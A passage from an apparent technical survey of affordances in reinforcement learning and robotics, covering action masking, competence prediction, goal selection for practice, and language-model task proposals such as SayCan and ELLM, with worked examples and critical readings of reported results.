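where V\* is the best return available from that state. Zahavy and colleagues give the second factor as 10¹⁰ for γ = 0.99. The total is less alarming when returns are large: if V\* is 100, the most possible with rewards of at most 1, the formula gives a million. Either number is far more than an agent needs to learn that the game refuses a command.

Neural networks add another problem, which Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyse. A policy gradient algorithm directly lowers the probability of actions that turn out badly. In Craftax, a survival game with dungeons and 43 actions, "descend" works only on a staircase. Each time the agent tries it elsewhere, training lowers its probability, and because one network handles all states, the probability also falls on staircases that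 the agent hasn't yet reached. For a simplified network with fixed features, they prove that

P(descend on an unvisited staircase) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the accumulated downward push. K grows faster when the network represents staircases and ordinary ground similarly. An untrained agent chooses "descend" with probability 1/43, or about 0.023, and K = 5.5 is enough to bring the bound down to about 0.0001. In the experiment, the probability on staircases fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. This is a false negative that no classifier produced: the network treated failure on flat ground as a reason not to try the stairs.

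A mask prevents this, but the agent then never has to learn when "descend" works. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained some masked agents to predict the mask as well, and tested whether the prediction could replace it. The table gives average returns in Craftax for three kinds of network:

| Network | Never masked | Masked in training and testing | Masked in training only | Trained to predict the mask, tested with its own predictions |
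|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid with memory | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 43.2 |

The agents without a mask eventually closed most of the gap, which fits the idea that masks help mainly early in learning. In an easier version of the game, the hybrid network did slightly better without a mask (19.2 against 18.9). An agent that had always relied on a mask failed completely without one.

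Replacing the true mask with the one the agent learned to predict lowered its score by about 11%, from 48.8 to 43.2. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the loss as 2% because they compare 43.2 with the 43.9 scored by an agent that never had a mask.

They avoid the false negative problem because the game supplies the correct label for every action during training. The labels also mark unsafe actions, such as walking into lava, as invalid even though they are possible. They suggest using the method for robots that will work in the real world but train in simulation, where labels are easier to get. Other recent work gets the mask entirely from an outside source. In *VAM* (2026), for example, a language model playing chess receives the list of allowed moves in its prompt.

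### Predicting the success of a given policy

An agent can also treat competence as the thing to predict. Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, define an affordance as an option together with a prediction of how well it will turn out. The prediction is a *general value function*, which works like an ordinary value function but replaces the reward with any number the agent wants to track, called the *cumulant* c:

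V(s) = E[ c₁ + γ(s₁)c₂ + γ(s₁)γ(s₂)c₃ + … ]

The expectation is over trajectories in which the agent follows the option's policy from state s. The factor γ(s) is the usual discount multiplied by the probability that the option continues in s, so the sum includes nothing after the option ends. If c is 1 at the moment of success and 0 otherwise, the option ends on success, and there is no discounting, then V(s) is the probability that the option succeeds, which is the competence C(π, s, g) defined in the first section.

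The agent usually learns V by *temporal-difference learning*, which moves each prediction toward the prediction made one step later instead of waiting for the final result. Suppose the arm reaches the handle half the time and, once it holds the handle, opens the drawer nine times in ten. Its prediction at the start should be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An attempt that reaches the handle and then slips still raises the prediction for the states leading up to the handle, whereas a classifier would label all of them failures. The agent can also learn about one policy from data collected under another.

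Graves and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car turning left across traffic. The same gap may lead to a safe turn under one policy and a collision under another, and the driver needs to know which outcome to expect without predicting exactly when a crash would happen. Other cumulants could track passenger comfort or the firmness of a grasp. They support their case by reviewing existing robots and predictions, and do not run a new experiment comparing the approach with masks or classifiers.

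A prediction of competence that is accurate for the agent's current policy may greatly underestimate what is possible in the task. This matters little when the skills are finished, as in the robot system SayCan, which uses the value functions of its pretrained skills to predict competence. While the agent is still learning, records of its past results go out of date. *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for an option's *initiation set*, the states in which the agent may start the option. If the agent excludes a state early, it stops practising there, so the state tends to stay excluded even as the policy improves elsewhere.

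One approach uses a general value function V to track the current policy's chance of success. In one version, V weights the examples used to train a classifier. A recorded success gets weight V and a recorded failure gets weight 1 − V. If a robot arm now opens a drawer 80% of the time from some position, an old failure there gets a weight of only 0.2.

They also add a bonus for recent change in V, so that the agent keeps practising where its skill is improving. Suppose an option may start wherever V plus the bonus exceeds 0.5. A state whose V has risen from 0.1 to 0.35 gets a bonus of 0.25, for a total of 0.6, so the option may still start there although it usually fails. Bagaria and colleagues report that their method learned better initiation sets faster than existing methods in a grid world and in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It also found promising grasps for a simulated robot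 arm. Unlike HAL, this method keeps the probability of success separate from the bonus that encourages practice.

The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes *skill chaining*, in which the agent learns which states its last option works from, then creates a new option to reach them. If it misses some of these states, the new option has to reach a smaller set than necessary. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) records which subgoals the low-level policy failed to reach, and balances this with a separate policy that explores rarely visited regions.

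### Keeping the actions that help

A third kind of method ignores possibility and learns which actions are useful. Designers sometimes distinguish between what is possible and what is useful by hand. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses one mask to rule out impossible moves in a paint shop's storage lanes, such as putting an item in a full lane, and two others to force the moves that people consider best whenever they are possible.

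*GrASP: Gradient-Based Affordance Selection for Planning* (Veeriah, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to propose actions that are useful for planning. The method is for agents with a continuous range of actions, where a planner can't consider every one. The network proposes a few actions, often four, for each state, and the planner looks ahead from each. With four proposals and two steps of look-ahead, it evaluates 16 action sequences. The program then calculates how a small change to each proposal would alter the plan's estimated value, and adjusts the network to raise that value.

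Veeriah and colleagues compared GrASP with TD3, a standard method that learns without a model. In three tasks with pretrained options for moving to any position, TD3 learned almost nothing in 500,000 steps, while GrASP did far better. In one of these tasks, the agent had to collect three objects in a given order, and one version of GrASP learned to use its three proposals for trips to the three objects. GrASP also learned faster or ended with higher performance than TD3 in eight of nine simulated control tasks. It showed no improvement in the ninth, swinging up a pole on a moving cart.

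Using several proposals helped less consistently. With only one proposal, the network is simply a policy. Compared with using one proposal, using four led to better final performance on four of the nine tasks, worse on three, and about the same on two.

Such proposals can leave out things the agent is able to do. In another option task, a simulated four-legged robot earned a reward for each apple it reached and none for reaching a bomb. GrASP learned to propose trips to the apples and to avoid the bombs, although the robot's options could also take it to the bombs. If its next job were to clear the bombs away, the task would be achievable, but none of its learned proposals would help.

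## Can affordances tell an agent which goals to practise?

In most of the systems described so far, a person chose the task, such as delivering a taxi passenger or collecting apples. A robot that must prepare for tasks nobody has specified yet has to set its own goals and practise reaching them. It learns almost nothing from practising a goal it already reaches every time, or one that no policy could reach.

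Impossible goals can greatly outnumber possible ones. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, simulated a point that could move only within a thin slab of a larger space, while its practice goals could lie anywhere in that space. The point could reach 20% of the space in two dimensions but only about 1/4,300 of it in six, where an agent that picked goals at random would spend nearly all its time on impossible ones. The problem is worse when goals are camera images, because almost no random arrangement of pixels shows a scene.

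An agent can narrow its choice of practice goals by looking at what is in front of it, since a closed drawer suggests the goal of opening it. Or it can ignore what the objects are and choose goals based on its past successes and failures.

### Practising imagined outcomes

Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues (2021) present visuomotor affordance learning (VAL) in *What Can I Do Here? Learning New Skills by Imagining Visual Affordances*, which is separate from Khetarpal and colleagues' similarly titled 2020 paper. They use "affordance" in the outcome sense, to mean a picture of how the scene could look later. The robot learns from recordings made with other objects, then practises alone with a new one for a few minutes. Afterwards, an experimenter gives it a goal image to match.

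To make the recordings, a person steered a robot arm through 830 short episodes of moving toys, putting them in a tray, opening and closing drawers, and covering and uncovering pots. The episodes involved 10 drawer handles, 10 pot handles and 40 toys, with 60 other objects as distractions. VAL learns three things from these recordings.

The first is a compact description of images. A blog post by members of the team (2021) explains that an encoder network reduces a 48 × 48 colour image, which contains 6,912 numbers, to 144 numbers. A decoder learns to rebuild the image from these. The robot also uses the compact description, z, to judge its own success. If z_g describes the goal image, the reward is

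r(z, z_g) = 0 if ‖z − z_g‖ ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise

so no person has to score the attempts.

The next component, the affordance model, is a network that learns p(z_t | z_0), the probability of each later image in a recording given the first image. In a new scene, the robot encodes the current image and samples a possible outcome from this distribution. When Khazatsky and colleagues tested the model on a drawer with an unfamiliar colour and handle, its samples showed a red drawer, open in some and closed in others. The colour was wrong, but opening the drawer was still a sensible goal to practise. A model that generated images without using the scene as input failed completely.

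Finally, VAL trains a goal-conditioned policy on the recordings alone, using a reinforcement learning algorithm that can keep learning once the robot starts acting. To use each recorded step for several goals, VAL sometimes replaces the original goal with an outcome the arm reached later in the same episode, or with an imagined one, and recalculates the reward.

During practice, the robot repeatedly samples an imagined goal, tries to reach it, stores the attempt and updates the policy. In one example from the blog post, the imagined goal was an open drawer, and the robot pulled the drawer all the way out. The attempt missed the goal but was useful experience for the next update.

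Khazatsky and colleagues tested five tasks with objects that were not in the recordings. Practice consisted of ten attempts and took less than five minutes. The baseline, CCRIG, is an earlier method that also imagines goals from the current scene, but with a weaker image model:

| Task | VAL before practice | VAL after | CCRIG before | CCRIG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up a shoe | 12.5% | 50% | 0% | 16.6% |
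| close a drawer | 25% | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| open a drawer | 62.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| put an object in a tray | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| put a lid on a pot | 37.5% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |

VAL's success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so each task probably had eight test trials. If so, drawer opening went from five successes to eight, which could easily be luck. But successes across all five tasks rose from 13 to 33 out of 40, which is far too large an increase to be chance.

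It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the choice of goals. CCRIG differs from VAL in both its image model and its training on past data, and the real-robot test did not include VAL's policy practising on goals chosen another way. The five minutes of practice also depended on earlier recordings, which contain 61,482 steps, or about 3.4 hours of a person steering the arm at the robot's rate of five steps per second.

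In simulation, Khazatsky and colleagues varied the amount of recorded data the robot started with. Before practice, the robot grasped unfamiliar objects about 35% of the time, and more data barely changed this. After 150,000 steps of practice, it succeeded about 65% of the time with the most data and 40% with the least. More data therefore made practice more effective. The data also trained the policy, so the improvement may not have come from better imagined goals.

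### What successful recordings leave out

Every recording in VAL's prior data ends in an outcome that a person achieved by steering the same robot arm. The robot's body can therefore produce each of these outcomes, at least with the recorded objects.

But the model learns what people have done in scenes that look like this one, not what is achievable here. Suppose that, among recordings of scenes like the table with the drawer, pot and block, 60% end with the drawer open, 30% with the block moved and 10% with the lid off the pot. A model that fits these recordings perfectly assigns the same probabilities, which reflect only how often people chose each task. All three tasks are achievable, so a model of achievability would give each a probability near 1.

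The data also omit failed attempts, so if some drawers were locked, nothing would link a closed drawer to a failed pull. The model will generate the goal of opening a locked drawer as readily as an unlocked one. It will also rarely or never generate the goal of pushing the pot to the back of the table if nobody did that in the data, even though the arm could.

Practice doesn't correct these errors in the algorithm as published. Khazatsky and colleagues write in their abstract that the robot updates both its skills and its outcome model, but the listed steps of online practice update only the policy and its value function, so a robot facing a locked drawer would go on imagining it open.

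### Goals from other people's videos

Steering a robot by hand is slow, so in *Visual Affordance Prediction for Guiding Robot Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Gupta and Tulsiani (2023) trained their outcome model on existing data instead. They used pairs of frames from three public collections, one of videos of people handling everyday objects and two of robot data. The model compresses the image of a scene into a grid of codes, then generates the codes of a possible later image one at a time, each depending on the original scene and the codes generated so far. The researchers did not retrain it on images from their own laboratory.

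A robot arm then practised with toys, bottles, cloths and blocks. At the start of each attempt, it sampled a goal image from the model and tried to match it. The policy learned by imitating the robot's own attempts, treating each one as a demonstration of how to reach the outcome it produced. If the robot tried to stack two blocks but only pushed one of them 10 cm, the policy still learned how to push a block 10 cm.

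For comparison, Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried two weaker image generators and a curiosity method, which seeks out situations whose results the agent predicts badly. They report success rates over ten trials:

| Source of practice | Pushing | Pick and place | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| their outcome model | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| curiosity | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| conditional VAE (weaker generator) | 30% | 20% | 10% |
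| Pix2Pix (weaker generator) | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The lead over curiosity is 19 successes to 12 out of 30, which is encouraging but could be chance. The failure of the weaker generators is more informative. Bharadhwaj and colleagues believe that these generators produced images of either arrangements the robot couldn't reach or scenes identical to the starting one. The method was supposed to avoid such impossible or already mastered goals, and a robot practising on them did worse than one with no affordance model.

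Judging an outcome model by its images is also risky, because an outcome that looks plausible to people may be one the robot can't achieve. Forty online workers compared the generated images and chose the main model's as the more plausible result of handling the objects in 70% of comparisons with Pix2Pix and 76% with the conditional VAE. They were judging whether somebody could arrange the objects that way. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately leave out how an outcome comes about, and note that a baby may understand that fruit can be cut without being able to cut it. Leaving this out is a weakness for a robot choosing what to practise, because videos of human hands can include outcomes that a two-fingered gripper will never reach.

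### Goals from the agent's own record

Other methods estimate from experience which goals are worth practising. They need no idea of what a drawer is.

Florensa and colleagues practise *goals of intermediate difficulty*. If R(g) is the current policy's probability of reaching goal g, the agent practises g when

0.1 ≤ R(g) ≤ 0.9

After each round of practice, the program calculates the fraction of attempts that reached each goal and labels the goal as inside or outside this band. A generator network then learns to propose new goals like those inside it. A third of the practice goals come from earlier rounds, so the agent doesn't forget how to reach them. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot learned faster this way than with random goals, although only about 20% of the goals it practised fell inside the band.

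The rule assumes that a policy can reach every reachable goal reliably. If a drawer jams at random half the time, the success rate settles at 0.5 and the agent practises that drawer forever.

*Learning progress* avoids this trap, because a success rate that stays at 0.5 shows no progress. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, divide goals into N types, such as reaching a point, pushing a cube and stacking two cubes. On a tenth of its episodes, the agent tests itself. Its competence C at a type is its success rate over the last l tests of that type, and its learning progress is

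LP = C(now) − C(l tests ago)

It then chooses type i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / Σ|LP|

The ε term gives the agent a small chance of picking any type at random. The absolute value makes the agent return to skills it is losing. In one test, Colas and colleagues shifted the simulated robot's perception of one cube partway through training. The agent regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose types at random.

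Colas and colleagues also added up to seven types of impossible goal, such as pushing a cube that was out of reach. With all seven added, an agent that chose at random among the eleven types would spend only 36% of its time on the four possible ones. The advantage of choosing goals by learning progress rather than at random grew as they added impossible types.

A third rule favours *novelty*. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, fit a model q to the states the agent has visited, and then give each visited state the weight

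w(s) = q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0

Suppose the drawer is shut in 90% of the states an arm has visited and open in 10%. With α = 0, the arm picks an open drawer as its practice goal 10% of the time. With α = −0.5, the share rises to 25%, and with α = −1 it reaches 50%. Under some assumptions, repeating this process spreads the agent's goals evenly over every state it can reach, even though it didn't know at the start which states it could reach.

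Pong and colleagues tried this on a real robot facing a door, with no recordings and no reward for opening it. After about five and a half hours, the robot could, in 95% of tests, move the door to the angle shown in a goal image. The same method without the weighting began to open the door only after five hours.

These rules have no settled ranking. Florensa and colleagues found that a learning-progress method explored less efficiently than theirs. Pong and colleagues found that their method, Skew-Fit, made significant progress in a maze where Florensa's method did not. Both groups adapted the rival method to their own test.

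All three rules also need a designer to decide what counts as a good goal. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes the same point about curiosity and related methods, which rely on an engineered signal such as novelty or learning progress. It studies what an already capable agent does when nothing specifies which activities are worth pursuing, and reports that the agent's behaviour can resemble play and produce reusable knowledge.

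### When the two estimates disagree

Imagine that the arm at the table has five goals to choose from. One drawer is locked but looks the same as the other. The numbers are invented, and the outcome model has learned from recordings like VAL's:

| Goal | Achievable? | Does the outcome model propose it? | Successes, earlier 20 tries | Successes, latest 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push the block to the middle | yes | yes | 19 | 19 |
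| open the unlocked drawer | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| open the locked drawer | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| push a block that is out of reach | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| push the pot to the back | yes | no | 2 | 8 |

The intermediate-difficulty rule selects only the pot, which has a success rate of 0.4. Learning progress is 0.3 for the pot and zero for everything else, so with ε = 0.2 the arm chooses the pot 84% of the time and each other goal 4% of the time. Skew-Fit gives extra weight to the pot at the back, because the arm has seen it there only a few times, but would hardly ever propose an open drawer, because the arm has never seen one.

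The outcome model makes the opposite choices. It proposes both drawers, a block that the arm can't reach and a block that the arm has already mastered, but never the pot.

The record is right about the pot but doesn't help tell the drawers apart. Suppose the arm's current policy would open the unlocked drawer on 5% of attempts. If learning progress gives that drawer 4% of the practice, the first success takes an average of 500 attempts across all goals. If the outcome model proposes it 30% of the time, the first success takes about 67. But the model also proposes the locked drawer 30% of the time, because it looks identical, and those attempts are all wasted.

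Bayes' rule offers a way to use both kinds of evidence. Say that 90% of drawers like these open, and that the arm succeeds on 5% of attempts when a drawer does open. After 20 failures, the probability that this particular drawer opens is

0.9 × 0.95²⁰ / (0.9 × 0.95²⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.76

and after 100 failures it is about 0.05. The arm should therefore persist well beyond 20 attempts before giving up. This calculation assumes that its skill stays the same, whereas an arm that was improving on other drawers could give up sooner. It also needs to know how often drawers open, including the ones nobody managed to open, and successful recordings can't supply that number.

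### Combining the estimates

Manoury, Nguyen and Buche (2019), in *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation*, use one estimate to choose what to practise and another to choose which object to practise on. Their simulated two-wheeled robot is in a room with nine cylinders. It can push the green ones, but the red ones are fixed. For each skill that the robot discovers, such as pushing, the system keeps a map of how quickly the robot's predictions are improving in different parts of the goal space. It uses this learning progress to choose a skill and a goal. A separate classifier, which learns from properties such as colour, radius and height, estimates which objects the skill applies to, and the robot tries the goal on the nearest suitable object. This works if an object's appearance shows what the robot can do with it, as colour does here, but it would fail with a locked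 drawer that looks the same as an unlocked one.

Practice goals can also be chosen using both demonstrations and the agent's record. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) starts from demonstrations of robot tasks, such as opening a door or hammering, and matches the practice goals to what the agent can currently do. Its agent did much better than one with the same world model and policy network but without this way of choosing goals. It also learned faster than a method that moved through the demonstrations on a uniform schedule.

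An agent with one particular job has a further question to ask about each practice goal, namely whether it leads towards the job. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, choose among goals that the agent has already reached at least once, and pick the g with the highest value of

α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g\*) + βσ(g, g\*)]

Here s₀ is the starting state and g\* is the final target. V(s₀, g) is higher when the agent expects to get from s₀ to g more quickly, and σ is the disagreement among several networks that estimate V. The first bracket favours goals the agent can reach but is unsure about, and the second favours goals that may lie near the target. The program adjusts α to keep the agent succeeding on about half of its chosen goals.

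Suppose the target is an open drawer and α = 0.5, β = 1. These values are invented:

| Practice goal | V(s₀, g) | σ(s₀, g) | V(g, g\*) | σ(g, g\*) | First bracket | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gripper at the handle | −10 | 2 | −30 | 5 | −8 | −16.5 |
| block in the far corner | −12 | 8 | −45 | 5 | −4 | −22 |

A rule that looked only at achievability and novelty would practise moving the block. The full rule practises reaching for the handle.

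In mazes of more than three dimensions, methods without the second bracket consistently failed to reach the target within 50 million steps, while DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tried replacing the estimate V(g, g\*) with prior knowledge, either the straight-line distance to the target or a value function trained on a simpler robot in the same maze. Both made exploration only marginally faster, which is mild evidence that an agent can work out a useful direction for itself. This result doesn't count against affordances, because the added knowledge concerned which goals were relevant, and the agent was already choosing only among goals it had reached.

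*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly the benefit of knowing which goals are possible. Its agent is a small language model that acts in Little-Zoo, a text-only game. Each goal combines an instruction, such as growing a lion, with a set of objects in the scene. The agent must grow plants with water, use them to raise herbivores, and then feed those to carnivores, so growing a lion is impossible if there is no water. Of the goals the agent may practise, 80% are impossible, 16% involve only grasping an object, and 0.1% involve growing a carnivore.

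Gaven and colleagues compared ways of estimating learning progress. Tracking each of 25,000 goals separately is slow, because practice on one goal gives no information about the others. Their method, MAGELLAN, trains a copy of the language model to predict the agent's success rate on any goal from its description, so an attempt at one goal also changes the estimates for similar ones. MAGELLAN calculates learning progress as the difference between the copy's current prediction and that of an older version of the copy. A third method used groups of goals the experimenters made by hand, one for each family of possible goals and one for all the impossible ones.

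MAGELLAN was the only method without handmade groups that reached at least 90% success on every family. The agent with handmade groups learned faster, although the two methods estimated competence about equally well. Gaven and colleagues attribute the faster learning to exploration. When MAGELLAN picks goals at random, 80% are impossible and 0.1% are carnivore goals. The other agent's random picks are spread evenly over the five groups, so only 20% are impossible and another 20% are carnivore goals. This helps partly because the groups reflect what the scene permits and partly because the rare carnivore goals have their own group.

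MAGELLAN was not told which goals were impossible, but by the end of training its internal representations of goals separated the impossible ones from the rest and grouped them by the reason they were impossible. A few carnivore goals ended up among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not finished learning them. Costales and colleagues described the same false negative problem for milestones. The handmade groups do not have this problem because the experimenters knew the rules of the game.

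## Do language models know which tasks a scene permits?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. It learns from large amounts of writing, including recipes, manuals and encyclopaedias, which record much of what people know about everyday objects. It might therefore supply a prior on which tasks are achievable before a robot has tried anything. But the writing mostly describes what people do with human hands, and none of it describes the particular drawer in front of the robot.

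### Verbs from word vectors

Before large language models existed, Fulda, Ricks and colleagues (2017), in *What can you do with a rock?*, tried to extract affordances from *word vectors*. These are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words, so that words with similar contexts get similar numbers. The program learned its vectors from Wikipedia. Fulda and colleagues wrote down 15 pairs of a verb and a noun, such as "open door" and "sing song", and averaged the difference between the two vectors in each pair:

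a = (1/15) Σ (verbᵢ − nounᵢ)

To find out what an object affords, the program adds a to the object's vector and looks for the nearest verbs. In an invented example with two-number vectors, "song" is (1, 2) and "sing" is (1, 5), while "door" is (4, 1) and "open" is (4, 4). Subtracting each noun from its verb gives (0, 3), so a is (0, 3). If "drawer" is (4.2, 1), adding a gives (4.2, 4), and the nearest verb is "open".

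For "sword", the real vectors gave verbs such as "vanquish", "duel" and "wield". For "apple", they gave "install", "download" and "reboot", because Wikipedia covers the company more than the fruit. The method's only input is the word, so it returns the same verbs for a locked drawer as for an open one.

Fulda and colleagues also wanted only actions that seem reasonable, a narrower set than those that are possible. They point out that a person can physically eat a pencil. A missing verb is therefore weak evidence that an action is impossible.

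The method was tested on 50 text adventure games similar to Zork. An ordinary learning agent chose among the 1,000 most common verbs, while the affordance agent cut these to 30 for each object. The affordance agent scored points in 16 games and the ordinary agent in 12. Among those 16, the affordance agent did better in 12 and worse in one. Its best result, when it filtered both verbs and nouns, was 31% of a game's maximum score, compared with 4% for the ordinary agent.

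Fulda and colleagues also tried shortening the list to 30 random verbs, verbs that often appear near the noun in Wikipedia, or verbs from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. These filters failed, and tended to remove the commands that earned points. The affordance agent was also partly protected from this error because it always kept the compass directions and six basic verbs, such as "get" and "open", regardless of the vector results.

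### Useful times possible

By 2022, language models could turn "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into a sensible list of steps, but those steps might require a vacuum cleaner that the kitchen doesn't have. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) combined a language model with estimates of what a robot could do at that moment. The system, SayCan, ran on a one-armed wheeled robot with a set of ready-made skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the apple".

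For every skill, SayCan calculates two numbers. The language model supplies p(ℓ | i), the probability that the description ℓ is the right next step for instruction i. A success score supplies p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot completes the skill from its current state s. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product,

p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

and SayCan then adds that step to the text and scores every skill again, until "done" wins. The product assumes that a skill helps if it is the right one and succeeds, and that a failed skill contributes nothing.

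Suppose someone asks for an apple, which is on a counter 10 m away and out of the robot's reach. The language scores and the score for picking up are invented:

| Skill | Language score | Success score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the apple | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| put down the apple | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Using the language score alone, the robot would try to pick up an apple that isn't there. Multiplying that score by the success score makes it go to the counter first. Once it arrives, the success score for picking up the apple might rise to 0.9 and the language score to 0.8, and their product, 0.72, would be higher than that of any other skill.

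Only the score for picking up is learned. It comes from a value function trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Ahn and colleagues found that its value was about 0.2 when a pick was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded, so they rescaled that range to run from 0 to 1. They set the other scores by hand. The score for driving depends on the distance d in metres. (The printed formula leaves out d, evidently by mistake. It was probably meant to be (100 − d)/100, which gives the 0.9 in the table.) Putting something down always scores 1, because they found that the language model understood that this has to come after a pick. "Done" always scores 0.1.

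SayCan's learned "affordance" score for picking up objects comes from the value function of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The robot picks things up with a different policy, trained to imitate human demonstrations, because that policy succeeded more often. The score therefore estimates the competence of a related policy.

Ahn and colleagues tested the robot with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged the plan correct for 84% of the instructions. This fell to 67% when the robot ignored the success scores and took the skill with the highest language score, and to 74% when the language model wrote its plan freely and a program matched each step to the nearest skill.

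The success scores helped most where the right step depended on the state of the room. Eleven instructions were of this kind, such as one to put a can on the counter when the robot was already holding the can. The robot planned seven of them correctly with the scores and two without. For 15 instructions that spelled out the steps, it planned 93% correctly with or without the scores. Eleven is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because the language model has general knowledge of how to fetch a drink and lacks only the facts about this room.

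The robot carried out 74% of the instructions successfully in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one. For the drawer skills, a handmade score rated everything as possible whenever the robot was next to the drawer, even putting a can into a closed drawer. The correct order of steps therefore had to come from the language model and the examples in its prompt. The plans were right for all 21 drawer requests, but the robot completed only a third of them, mostly because it failed to open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

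### A language model lists the actions

SayCan gets its estimate of what is possible from outside the language model. In 2026, Khetarpal and colleagues used language models to identify possible actions and predict their results. Their simulated arm had to move three, five or seven coloured blocks close together. A language model received a text description of the scene and listed the actions the scene afforded. A language model then predicted the next state for only those actions, which makes it a partial model. For comparison, a "full" model predicted the result of any action.

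The planner ran up to four simulated searches from each state, each at most ten states deep, looking for a state that earned the reward. With three blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues also tried an "oracle", a program that always listed the correct actions. All results are averages over four random seeds:

| Blocks | Measure | Full model | Model with listed actions | Model with oracle list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
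| 3 | search score | 0.0 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| 3 | searches needed | more than 4 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | calls to the language model | 40 | 43.25 | 15.75 |
| 3 | steps to finish the job | more than 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | search score | 0.09 | 0.22 | – |
| 5 | calls to the language model | 40 | 40 | – |
| 5 | reward when acting | 0.79 | 1.56 | – |
| 7 | reward when acting | −0.84 | 0.21 | – |

The search score is the average reward the planner found in its imagined runs, and the last two rows give the reward the arm then earned in the simulator.

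Listing the actions first helped at every size. The evidence is weakest for seven blocks, where the reward of 0.21 has a standard deviation of 0.62 across four seeds. The oracle did better than the language model with three blocks, which suggests that the language model's lists contained errors, since the two planners shared a predictor.

Without the oracle, the planner ran fewer searches but called the language model as often as the full model did, or slightly more, probably because making the list also takes calls. Khetarpal and colleagues describe the planner as needing marginally more calls without the oracle, but it made 43.25, nearly three times the 15.75 it made with the oracle. An affordance filter reduces computation only if it takes much less computation than the predictions it replaces.

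The experiment also does not show that the model worked out for itself what the arm could do. People had written four rules into its prompt, for example that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it. The model had to apply these rules to a description of the scene, which is easier than discovering them and much easier than seeing from a camera image that a block is covered.

The accuracy of the list matters even when the predictions are perfect. A planner with a perfect simulator failed completely when its lists were badly wrong, and its success at stacking three blocks rose as the lists became more accurate.

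### Proposing tasks from the objects present

A language model can also suggest whole tasks, as the image models in the previous section suggested outcomes. Three systems do this in different settings. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used the method, called ELLM, to guide exploration in a game. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *RoboGen*, generated practice tasks for simulated robots. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, sent real robots around office buildings to collect data. All three groups had people judge or label the proposals:

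| System | Source of the proposals | What it filters out | Proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Codex, from a text description of the scene | goals already achieved in the same episode | 64.9% were sensible and achievable |
| RoboGen | GPT-4, from a list of an object's parts and joints | unsuitable 3D models of objects | 142 of 155 had a correctly built scene (92%) |
| AutoRT | a language model, from a description of a camera image | tasks that a second prompt rejects | 62 of 75 were feasible before filtering (83%) |

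The three percentages measure different things, so they don't rank the systems.

ELLM ran in Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft, with the language model Codex suggesting tasks. Of Codex's suggestions, 13.6% did not suit the situation, 16.4% went against common sense and 5.0% were impossible under the game's rules. Most of the impossible ones would have been reasonable in the real world, such as building a house, which was impossible only because Crafter has no houses.

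These errors did less damage than one would expect from the percentages. The agent earns a reward whenever a caption of what it just did is close enough in meaning to any of the current suggestions, so an impossible suggestion never produces a reward. Omissions are more serious. Codex never proposed making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that such a gap can permanently keep the agent from learning a key skill. They propose adding a reward for novelty or telling the model what the agent has achieved so far. Despite the errors and omissions, the agent unlocked about six achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for methods that only sought novelty and about nine for an agent rewarded using the true list of sensible goals.

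Du and colleagues also tested yes-or-no questions in Housekeep, a simulated home in which the agent puts misplaced objects where they belong. They asked a language model whether each object belonged in each place. The model recognised 88% to 94% of the wrong pairings in the four test rooms, but only 50% to 88% of the right ones. Exploration worked much better in the two rooms where the model recognised more of the right pairings. These questions are more about where objects usually belong than about what the robot can do, since it can leave a vase in the kitchen sink.

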